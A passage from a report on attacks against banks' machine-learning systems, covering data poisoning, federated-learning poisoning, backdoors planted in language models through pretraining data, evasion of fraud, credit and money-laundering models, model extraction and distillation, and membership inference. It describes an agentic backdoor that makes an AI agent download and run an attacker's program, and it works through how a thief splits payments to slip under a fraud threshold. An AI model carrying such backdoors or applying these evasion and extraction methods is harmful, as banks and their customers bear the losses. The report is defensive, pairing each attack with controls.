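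Other evidence suggests that scattered errors do less damage. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests on images of handwritten digits. With 20% of the training set poisoned, logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, lost seven percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one. Kure and colleagues' random forest lost 23 points with 5% of labels flipped. Fraud is much rarer than any one digit, which could explain part of this difference but probably not all of it.

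The ranking of the two models reverses when an attacker targets one chosen case. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) added exact copies of a single record with the wrong label. This almost always flipped the random forest's prediction for that record but hardly ever flipped logistic regression's, probably because decision trees can isolate a small region around a few identical records, whereas logistic regression fits one pattern to all the data. A bank therefore needs to decide which attack worries it more before choosing a "robust" type of model.

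Alparslan focused mainly on tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model that arrives already trained and predicts a new record's label from labelled examples supplied at the time of prediction. If a bank draws these examples from live data, a false record takes effect immediately, without waiting for the model to be retrained, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. The bank would then need to log which examples the model used for each prediction.

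Attackers can also plant backdoors through ordinary bank records. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) planted one in models trained on a bank's marketing records. Their trigger was a fixed shift in a record's fields, such as a somewhat different age and occupation, calculated to push a model towards the answer they wanted. They added the shift to 1% of the training records and gave those records the wanted label. XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, then gave that answer for 94–95% of new records with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary records fell by about one percentage point at most. They designed the trigger on a different type of model, so they did not need to know which type the victim would use.

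Four published defences mostly failed against this attack, and two of them never detected it. However, the attackers had full access to the training data, and the trigger could alter almost any field. A loan applicant can misstate an occupation but usually can't change the bank's own record of missed payments. Tajalli and colleagues also reported success rates above 99% on card-fraud data, but 99.8% of the payments in that set were genuine. A model that labels nearly every payment genuine will also label those with a trigger genuine, so the marketing results are better evidence.

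### Poisoning a model that banks train together

In federated learning, a central server averages the banks' proposed updates to the shared model. A dishonest bank can send a harmful update without falsifying any records.

In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, Nayak (2024) simulated 20 institutions, five of them malicious. Each malicious institution calculated an honest update, then reversed its direction and doubled its size. Nayak measured the results with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fraud-like cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

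| Set-up | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| All members honest, plain average | 84% | 0.722 |
| Five malicious, plain average | 68% | 0.030 |
| Five malicious, trimmed average | 77% | 0.393 |
| Five malicious, trimmed average plus privacy noise | 65% | 0.119 |

For each number in the model, the trimmed average discards the six highest and six lowest of the 20 proposed values and averages the other eight. This recovered about half of the lost performance. Most of that gain disappeared when members added random noise to their updates to protect customers' privacy, because the noise made honest and malicious values harder to tell apart.

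Nayak used 12,000 synthetic records and a crude attack. Trimming might do worse in practice, because a careful attacker would send values just inside the range that the server keeps. However, it is pessimistic to assume that a quarter of a banking consortium would turn malicious. When fewer than about 20% of the members were malicious, accuracy held up well even with plain averaging.

Privacy technology also makes poisoning harder to detect, as *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (2025) points out. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined update. This protects each bank's data but hides a malicious member's contribution. The server can't discard the most extreme updates if it can't see them individually, so a consortium that wants both privacy and protection against poisoning needs more elaborate cryptography or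 a server that its members trust.

### Backdoors in language models

A language model may already be poisoned when a bank buys it, because developers train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. For years researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random nonsense.

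With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce nonsense after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it, even though the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of its training text. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

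Producing nonsense is a fairly mild harm, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program whenever it encountered a file path containing the word "anthropic".

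The largest poisoned model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. The rate was 52% for the middle-sized model and 13% for the smallest, so larger models were more vulnerable. Counting any success in 32 attempts gives a higher rate than counting single attempts would, but a deployed agent may well meet the trigger that often. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard capability tests and the clean one 58.3%, so the tests did not reveal the poisoning. An attacker who wanted to reach a particular bank could presumably use the bank's name as the trigger in the same way, since its staff would supply it in their ordinary work.

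Hu and colleagues' 0.1% comes to about 100 million poisoned tokens (word fragments), whereas the other study's 250 documents contained about 420,000. Hu and colleagues still recorded some successes with roughly 500,000 tokens, but they needed far more to reach their headline rate. The studies therefore do not show that 250 web pages are enough to take over a bank's agent.

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests that included the name Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for requests with other names or no name, the new copy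 answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone leave the cause ambiguous, because the name and the number task always appear together. Training then links German mostly to the task, which has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1:

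strength = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76.

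This matters to a bank that tests a vendor's data by training a trial model on that data alone. The trial could look harmless, and the bank could then create the backdoor itself by mixing in its own similar records. General instruction data, which did not resemble the poison, produced no German answers. Testing the vendor's data and the bank's records together would be safer. Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and a digit classifier, and used no financial records, so how often a bank would create a backdoor this way is unknown.

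### Models, libraries and hosts from outside

An attacker can also tamper with a finished model instead of its training data. Someone with access to the model file can change its parameters directly or hide malicious software in it. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this tampering, because it leaves the data unchanged.

A bank that downloads a free pre-trained model risks both kinds of tampering. Fine-tuning the model on the bank's own clean data may not help much, since Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three rounds of clean post-training.

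Model files can be dangerous even if nobody uses the model. Some formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file. A data scientist who opens a malicious file to try out a model could therefore have passwords stolen. This is called a deserialisation attack. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent it by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but the numbers themselves can still contain a backdoor.

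Open-source libraries are a more familiar problem. The software that trains or runs a model typically depends on dozens of them, and a malicious update to any one could give an attacker access to the bank's data. FS-ISAC rates the inherent risk of software supply chain compromise as high, citing poisoned datasets and serious known flaws in open-source machine-learning packages.

With a hosted model, the bank sends prompts to a supplier's computers and never receives the model file. An intruder at the host could replace the model with an altered one, and the bank might notice only if the answers changed. The bank can send the same test questions every day and compare the answers, but this would not reveal a backdoor unless the questions included its trigger. Otherwise, the bank relies on the supplier's security, its contract and whatever supervisors require of suppliers.

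### What the controls can detect

No single control covers all these routes. The table lists the main options.

| Control | What it can detect or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting sources | Suppliers that cannot explain how they collect and label data | A bribed employee at a careful supplier |
| Access limits on training and fine-tuning data | Changes by staff or intruders with no reason to edit the data | False records that arrive through normal business, such as staged payments |
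| Cryptographic hashes | Any change to a file after its publisher calculated the hash | Anything wrong with the file before then |
| Component inventory | Whether the bank uses a package or model with a newly reported flaw | Flaws nobody has reported, and components missing from the list |
| Scanning model files | Known kinds of dangerous loading instructions | Backdoors in the parameters |
| Data cleaning | Duplicates, impossible values, labels that conflict with similar records | Plausible records with no visible fault |
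| Robust training | Undue influence from a few extreme records or participants | Poison that stays within the normal range |

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If somebody changes even one parameter in a model, its code no longer matches the publisher's. The bank should get the publisher's code through a separate channel, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the code. A match proves only that the file hasn't changed since the publisher calculated the code, so a model whose developer unknowingly trained it on 250 poisoned documents would still match.

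A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials (SBOM), lists the packages and models inside a system. It does not detect attacks by itself, but when somebody reports a flaw in a package, the bank can use it to find every affected system in minutes instead of asking each team. FS-ISAC lists tampering with the inventory as a separate threat, so the bank should restrict who can edit it.

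Data cleaning works best when the bank knows what to look for. In the payments example, analysts could search for undisputed payments that closely resemble confirmed frauds, or for groups of new accounts that mostly pay each other. They would also find some honest customers with unusual habits, and deleting those records would cause more false alarms. Cleaning would have failed against Clarke and colleagues' number lists because each list looked ordinary.

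Robust training has a similar drawback. Many methods reduce the influence of records that differ from the rest, but real fraud is also rare and unusual, so a careless implementation could weaken the model as much as an attacker would. Capping the number of training records from any one account seems safer. A criminal who stages payments to poison the data would then have to recruit more people, giving the bank more chances to notice.

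For poisoned payment labels, the most useful addition is probably a separate test set of frauds that investigators have confirmed without relying on customers' disputes. In the phone scheme, the model would catch far fewer of those frauds after retraining, and the bank could go back to the previous version. If the bank has also recorded which data went into each version, it can remove the suspect records and retrain.

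A test set gives little protection against a backdoor in a purchased language model, because the bank does not know the trigger. But the bank can still limit what the model can do. Hu and colleagues' agent had to download a program from the attacker's website. A network rule that allows connections only to approved addresses would normally block that download, even if nobody had found the backdoor.

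## Evading fraud, credit and money-laundering models

An attacker who can't tamper with a model or its training data can still look for inputs that it misjudges. This is evasion. In finance it amounts to a search for the cheapest change that gets a payment or an application past the model:

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≤ threshold and x′ being feasible

Here x is what the attacker would ideally submit and x′ is what they submit instead. The cost includes money, effort and lost proceeds. An input is feasible if the attacker can produce it and the bank's systems will accept it.

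Suppose a bank gives each payment a score and blocks any payment that scores above 0:

score = −3 + 0.002 × amount in pounds + 1.5 if the payee is new + 1 if the device is foreign

A thief abroad has stolen a customer's login and wants to send £1,500 to a new payee. The payment scores −3 + 3 + 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the bank blocks it. A £200 payment scores −0.1 and passes, as does any payment up to £250, so the thief can move the whole £1,500 in six payments. Using the customer's own phone would raise the limit to £750, but stealing or infecting a phone is harder than splitting a payment.

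Now suppose the bank adds 0.3 to the score for each earlier payment that day. A second payment of £200 scores 0.2, and the bank blocks it. The thief could still send £250 and then £100, but a third payment of even £1 would score above 0 and be blocked. At £350 a day, the thief would need five days to take £1,500, which gives the customer time to notice. Features that record past behaviour make evasion harder because the thief can't undo payments already made. But the same rule would also block an honest customer on holiday who tried to pay a third new person in one day.

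### How financial data differ from images

Much of the research on evasion deals with images, where an attacker changes many pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. A fraudster has less freedom in some respects. Besides being unable to edit the bank's own records, a fraudster has to keep each category valid. A card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard, as Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *FraudBench*, a set of tests for fraud and credit models. Other fields must agree with each other. For a loan of L over t months at a monthly interest rate of r, the monthly instalment has to be:

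instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of about $332, so ordinary software could reject an altered record showing $250 before it reached the model.

In other respects the fraudster has more freedom. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) observes that investigators check only the few payments that seem most suspicious, so a payment that gets past the model needn't look normal to a person. It needn't resemble the original plan either, as with the six payments of £250. The fraudster's limit is cost. *CaFA* (2025), which presents a method for attacking models that use tabular data, looks for small changes partly because they can save the attacker money.

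### What the attacker knows

In the example, a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model, would calculate the £250 limit directly from the formula. Few outsiders know this much, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case, which can include an attacker who knows the defences (NIST, 2025).

A black-box attacker, who sees only the decisions, would have to try payments of different sizes to find the limit. Grey-box attackers might know that the bank counts payments per day but not how much each one adds to the score. Some train a substitute model on similar data, find inputs that fool it, and hope the same inputs will fool the bank's model. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that models for detecting card fraud are susceptible to such transferred attacks.

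FS-ISAC rates the inherent risk of evasion as medium, partly because white-box attacks require details of the algorithm and banks protect their internal data. This is a good reason to expect few white-box attacks, but it has little bearing on black-box attacks, which don't need those details.

### Learning from blocked cards

An attacker can often make thousands of practice attempts against an image classifier, but a card thief has to test a fraud model with real payments, and a failed one may get the card blocked. Lunghi and colleagues designed a black-box attack around this problem. Their program uses reinforcement learning to choose details of a payment, such as the amount. It receives a reward if the payment passes and gradually favours the choices that worked.

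They tested it on simulated card payments against two detectors, a random forest and a neural network, each of which caught just over 80% of ordinary frauds. The table gives the average share of fraudulent payments that the detectors missed.

| What the program controlled | Random forest, first 300 payments | Random forest, 4,000 payments | Neural network, first 300 payments | Neural network, 4,000 payments |
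|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the histories of cards and payment terminals | 15% | 75% | 72% | 89% |
| Only the payment itself | 24% | 28% | 80% | 97% |

The random forest's results match the worked example. When the attacker could not change the histories, 28% of the payments passed, not far above the 18% of ordinary frauds that this detector missed anyway. The same restriction did not protect the neural network. It may have learned to let some unusual amounts outweigh a suspicious history, whereas in the example no amount is small enough to offset two earlier payments. A bank that adds history features should therefore test whether other fields can cancel them out.

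The random forest did worse on 250,000 real European card payments from 2013. When the attacker could not change three-quarters of the fields, 64–69% of the fraudulent payments got past the random forest and 96% got past the neural network. But the fields in that dataset are anonymised, so the researchers had to choose at random which ones the attacker controlled.

The 4,000-payment figures probably overstate the danger, since neither detector was updated during the attack and few thieves have that many cards. If every blocked payment made a card unusable, the first 300 payments in the table's bottom row would use up about 230 cards against the random forest. They would use up about 60 against the neural network, and a criminal group could more easily obtain that many.

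### Valid and invalid loan applications

A bank can mistake a vulnerable model for a safe one if it tests the model with an attack that produces mostly invalid records. *FraudBench* ran white-box attacks on a neural network that predicted defaults at Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with individual lenders. A standard attack changed the model's decision on thousands of loans, but on average only 3.7 of the altered records were valid. A modified version, which obeyed the instalment formula and changed only fields that a borrower controls, produced 2,832 valid records that changed the decision, or about 11% of the loans tested.

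On a set of online payments, limiting the attacker's control had the opposite effect. An attack that had to produce valid categories succeeded on about 94 of roughly 11,800 payments, but on only about four when it was also limited to the fields that a fraudster controls. According to the researchers, the results differed because the loan model relied heavily on fields that borrowers can influence, while the payment model relied heavily on records that only the company can edit.

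The researchers limited the statistical size of each change but not its cost, so some of the 2,832 changes might cost a borrower more than the loan is worth.

### Rerouting laundered money

Banks look for money laundering partly in patterns of transfers, such as funds that split among many accounts and later merge again. A graph neural network suits this task because it analyzes each transfer together with the accounts and transfers around it. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on such a network using simulated bank transactions. The attacker had white-box knowledge and could redirect its own illicit transfers to other criminal accounts, but couldn't change the amounts or alter other people's payments.

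The detection measure was PR-AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model catches more rare cases with fewer false alarms. PR-AUC fell by less than 5% when the attacker redirected up to 5% of the illicit transfers, and by up to 20% when the attacker redirected as many as half. Redirecting transfers at random lowered it much less.

That is a fairly modest gain for launderers who know everything about the model and reorganise half their business. The gain may even be overstated, because the rules of the attack did not include account balances, so some redirected transfers could have left an account without enough money for its next payment.

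### Adversarial training

*FraudBench* notes that machine learning models do nearly all the screening of incoming payments, and similar models decide many loan applications. FS-ISAC devotes only one page to evasion, which is too little for models this widely used, but it lists three defences from NIST: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification.

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model, label the altered examples correctly and add them to the training data. This worked well in the money-laundering experiment. Even when the attacker redirected half the illicit transfers, the retrained model's performance fell only about as much as the original model's did under random redirection. Retraining changed PR-AUC on unaltered data by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

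Adversarial training also helped in the *FraudBench* loan test. The attack had cut the model's PR-AUC from 0.31 to 0.11, and the training brought it back to 0.32. However, the model was weak even before the attack, since a random ranking of those loans would score about 0.20.

A model trained against one attack may remain vulnerable to others. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans, altering only fields that an applicant might manipulate, such as income, existing debts and loan purpose. The table shows the share of defaults caught by one of the paper's models, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models).

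| Training data | Unaltered applications | Changes of a fixed size | Smallest changes that flip the decision | Random extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 66% | 51% | 74% |
| Includes fixed-size changes | 68% | 94% | 65% | 66% |
| Includes a mixture of attacks | 75% | 95% | 76% | 73% |

The figures of 94% and 95% look inflated, since the models did better on manipulated applications than on honest ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that changes of a fixed size leave a pattern that the model learns to recognise. The attack also seems to have altered only the applications of people who later defaulted, so the pattern itself identified defaulters. A real applicant who exaggerates by a different amount wouldn't leave that pattern. The column for the smallest changes is better evidence. There, the mixture raised the share of defaults caught from 51% to 76%.

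When trained only on fixed-size changes, the model caught 68% of defaults on unaltered applications instead of 76%. But it also rejected fewer good borrowers and ranked applicants by risk almost as well as before, so a lender could probably recover most of the difference by refusing loans at a lower risk score.

Niewzwaag and colleagues did not test gradient-boosted trees, which lenders use widely for credit scoring. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) points out that these models are not immune, citing attacks on them from 2016. More generally, NIST warns that developers adopt many defences in this field because they appear to work in practice, without proof that they will withstand new attacks.

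### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does offer a proof, though a narrow one. FS-ISAC describes it simply as adding noise to the input, but the guarantee depends on a further step. The system makes many noisy copies of each input, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority verdict. With two possible verdicts, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

R is called the certified radius. The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ, and p is the share of copies that receive the winning verdict. Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 93.3% becomes 1.5. In practice, the system uses a cautious estimate of p from a sample.

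Suppose the bank in the first example adds noise with a standard deviation of £100 to the amount. A £400 payment to a new payee from a foreign device is £150 over the limit. About 93.3% of its noisy copies score above 0, so the bank blocks it, and the certified radius R is 100 × 1.5 = £150. The guarantee is correct, because cutting the payment by less than £150 won't get it through, but the thief can cut it by £200. A certified radius is more useful for images, where an attacker has to stay close to the original to escape notice.

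Gaussian noise also works poorly on categories. A payee is either new or known, but noise might turn "new" from 1 into 0.7, a value that never appeared in the training data. The distance formula can also treat two changes as equally large when one is easy, such as changing the stated purpose of a loan, and the other may be impossible, such as changing a bankruptcy record. The bank could instead switch categories at random, which would give a guarantee that holds up to a certain number of changed fields. However, *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that guaranteed defences often scale poorly to data with many fields of different kinds.

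More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the model less accurate by hiding real differences, such as the one between a £200 payment and a £300 payment. Smoothing also takes more computing, since the bank may have to run the model hundreds of times on a payment it needs to approve within about a second.

### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model obeys a stated rule for every input in a defined range. Using the score that counts earlier payments, the bank could prove that its model always blocks a third payment in a day to a new payee from a foreign device. The amount can't be negative, so the score for such a payment is at least −3 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.6 = 0.1. This proof covers every possible amount, whereas testing could check only a sample.

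Proofs about neural networks are much harder. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off, and 100 such units have up to 2^100 combinations. Verification software can rule out most of these without checking them individually, but the work still grows quickly with network size. The software also supports only certain mathematical operations, the trade-off FS-ISAC mentions. A bank might have to choose a simpler model, and it would have to repeat the proof each time it retrained.

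The proof covers only the rule that the bank wrote down. A rule about three payments from one account does not stop a thief who has logins to three accounts. Some modest rules are still worth having, such as one that the score never falls when the number of earlier payments rises. Several popular tools for building tree models can enforce such a rule during training, so no separate proof is needed.

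### Controls outside the model

Limits on attempts are more useful against evasion than the cryptographic hashes that FS-ISAC lists among its controls, because an evasive payment is a new input chosen by the attacker and there is no original to compare it with. In the card experiment with full control, the program's average success against the random forest was 15% over the first 300 payments and 75% over 4,000, so an early cut-off would have prevented most of the learning. Against the neural network, it was already 72% over the first 300, so the limit would have to be much tighter. Thieves can also spread their attempts over many cards, so the bank should count attempts by device and payee as well.

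Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend checking influential fields against outside sources. If a lender takes income from payroll or tax records, the applicant no longer controls that field, whichever model the lender uses. Crude checks on the input are not a substitute. *FraudBench* tested replacing extreme values with more normal ones before they reached the model, which made no difference on the Lending Club data and made results worse on two payment datasets.

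Reviewers normally see only the payments that the model flags, so manual review misses successful evasions. Checking a random sample of the rest is slow. If two payments in 1,000 are fraudulent, somebody who reviews 1,000 passed payments will find about two frauds at best. Concentrating on payments that score just below the threshold is probably better, since an attacker looking for the easiest change that works tends to stop there. In the first example, a run of payments of exactly £250 would be a strong clue. The bank should also label any frauds it finds this way before it next retrains the model, which would otherwise learn to treat them as genuine.

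## Extracting models and the data inside them

A thief who finds by trial and error that £250 payments get through has learned one fact about the bank's model. With enough queries, an attacker can learn far more about the model itself or about the customers whose records it was trained on. FS-ISAC classes the first as model theft and groups three other, quite different losses under data extraction and leakage.

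| Loss | What the attacker sends | What comes back | What the attacker learns | Financial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Many chosen inputs | Scores, decisions or text | How the model behaves, and occasionally some of its parameters | A rival copies a lender's pricing |
| Membership inference | A record the attacker already has | An unusually confident output | Whether the record was in the training data | A model trained only on defaulters gives away a default |
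| Reconstruction | Part of a record | The missing part | Facts the attacker did not have | A model completes a customer's account number |
| Plain leakage | Often nothing; a stolen password may be enough | Stored prompts, logs and conversations | Whatever staff or customers typed | A merger plan that an analyst pasted into a chatbot |

### Copying a model through queries

Suppose a lender's website quotes interest rates from this formula:

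rate = 4% + 0.5% × (loan ÷ income) + 2% if the applicant has missed a payment

A rival that knows the form of the formula but not the three percentages can calculate them from three quotes. For an applicant with an income of £20,000 and a clean record, a £20,000 loan costs 4.5% and a £40,000 loan costs 5%. Adding a missed payment to the second application raises the rate to 7%. The rival can then undercut the lender on the borrowers it wants most. Real models have more inputs, and their effects interact, so a rival would normally send thousands of applications and train a substitute model on the answers. A website that shows only "approved" or "declined" reveals less per query, but ten queries are still enough to find a borrowing limit between £0 and £10,000 to within £10.

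Although nobody can solve for all the parameters of a large language model like this, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of two OpenAI models through ordinary paid access in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every possible next token. There are many more tokens than internal numbers, so the scores can't vary freely. With two internal numbers and three tokens, for example, every set of scores would lie on the same plane in three-dimensional space. An attacker who collects enough sets can count the dimensions and work out how the plane tilts.

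The attack showed that ada and babbage had 1,024 and 2,048 internal numbers at that point. It recovered the whole layer for under $20, apart from a choice of coordinates that the outputs don't reveal. Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. No one has extended the method to deeper layers, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) attributes this to limits on what the outputs reveal rather than to an undiscovered technique.

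Copying a model's behaviour is more practical. In distillation, developers send prompts to a strong model and train a weaker one on the answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model is disputed.

### Large-scale copying in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of making over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of these. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

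A joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), made broader accusations in September. It names six firms and puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. Some of its dates can't be right, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, and both came out later that year.

The same month, OpenAI described a different method in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The attackers targeted "protected reasoning", the model's normally hidden record of working through a task. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI attributed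 a core cluster of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI but published no technical evidence for this. Anthropic described its evidence only in general terms, such as matching network addresses and account metadata. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse. There is little doubt that large-scale copying took place, but it is less certain who directed each part of it.

In February 2024, FS-ISAC rated the inherent risk of model theft as low because there were no publicly known incidents and no published research demonstrating theft of an LLM. The claim about research was already doubtful, since *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes work from 2021 that reconstructed a fine-tuned version of BERT, an early language model. Carlini and colleagues published their attack a month after FS-ISAC's paper, and the campaigns of 2026 have since made the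 claim about incidents out of date.

However, these campaigns targeted AI companies' models, not banks' own. A low rating is still defensible for an assistant that only a bank's staff can reach, but not for a pricing or credit model that anyone on the internet can query. A bank may also have little legal protection against copying. Karim (2026) asks in *Stealing the mind of a machine* whether distillation is theft if nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. If it isn't, the bank would have to rely more on its terms of use.

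### Finding out who was in the training data

Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on. Suppose a bank trains a model only on borrowers who defaulted, to predict whether each will repay in full, in part or not at all. An investigator enters a businessman's age, income and debts, and the model predicts partial repayment with 97% confidence. A similar model that the investigator trained without the businessman's record makes the same prediction with 70% confidence. The gap suggests that the bank's training data included his record, and since everyone in that dataset defaulted, he probably did too.

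With a language model, the attacker sends a passage and gets back a loss for each token, which is higher for tokens the model rated less probable. The attacker then compares these losses with those from a model that never trained on the passage.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known attacks properly. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random training text a higher score than a random text that wasn't in the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. Against models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters that had seen each text once, AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, and larger models were not consistently more exposed. This is weak for an attack that needed 128 comparison models per target. But when they trained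 one small model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

Repetition matters to banks because fine-tuning usually involves several passes over a small dataset. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) reached an average AUC of 0.839 on fine-tuned models, against 0.754 for the best earlier method. Their method slides short windows along a text and counts how many indicate that the text was in the training data, rather than averaging the losses over the whole text. If a bank fine-tunes a model on debt-collection letters, words such as "arrears" become more probable in every such letter, including those outside the training data, and these large changes dominate the average.

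The attack found 14.6% of members when it wrongly flagged 1% of outsiders. The damage this does depends on what share of the people tested are members. Among 1,000 people of whom 500 are in the dataset, the attack would flag 73 members and 5 outsiders, so 94% of the people flagged would be members. If only ten of the 1,000 were members, it would flag one or two of them and about ten outsiders, so most of the flags would be wrong. The attack needs the model's losses on text that the attacker supplies, which some model-serving software returns on request. A bank that hosts its own model can turn this option off, though other attacks work from less information.

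Some earlier results looked stronger than they were. Hayes and colleagues point out that several studies reporting an AUC of about 0.8 used texts written after the model's training ended as their examples of text outside the training data, so an attack could score well just by recognising newer material. *CheckMIABench* (2026) identifies similar flaws and proposes splitting a single cleaned dataset into training and test texts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches the two groups on features such as date and quality, and adds a deliberately mismatched version to measure the effect of mismatches. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that even with a fair split, AUC and accuracy can reflect a model's architecture instead of memorisation. A bank testing its own model should at least hold back a random sample of customers from training for comparison.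 If it used the next year's customers instead, the test might mostly detect a rise in incomes.

### Recovering records and stored prompts

Reconstruction gives an attacker facts they didn't have. If a bank fine-tunes a model on customers' emails, an attacker could type "please send the refund to Maria Keller, account number" and the model could complete the sentence with her real number. With a predictive model, an attacker who knows everything about a borrower except their income could try each income band and keep the one that gives the most confident output.

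The income result does not by itself show memorisation, because a model that has learned that surgeons are well paid will suggest a high income for a surgeon it never trained on. The bank can test for memorisation by running the same attack on people it left out of the training data and comparing the results. For a language model, it can plant a few invented account numbers in the training text and then try to extract them. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership inference and the extraction of training text, so a model that resists one attack could still be vulnerable to the other.

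Plain leakage requires no statistics. An analyst pastes a draft merger agreement into a hosted model to get a summary, and the supplier stores the conversation. An intruder who reaches that store can read the agreement word for word. The bank's own logs may hold another copy. Staff can also see too much without anyone breaking in: if a document index ignores file permissions, an employee who asks about bonus policy might get a passage from a director's contract. (Injected instructions are another route to the same documents.)

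### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of training. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy. δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails, and it is zero in the strictest version.

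Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, whatever an attacker sees can multiply their odds that a record was in the data by at most e, or about 2.72. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore reach at most 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or about 73% confidence, and one who starts at 1% can reach only about 2.7%. With ε = 8, the guarantee offers almost no protection, because an attacker who starts at even odds could reach 99.97%.

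Banks need to check what the guarantee counts as one record. If it covers single payments and a customer has five in the data, the effective ε for that customer could be 5, which would allow an attacker 99.3% confidence. Most customers make far more than five payments, so a bank should normally define the guarantee per customer, which requires more noise.

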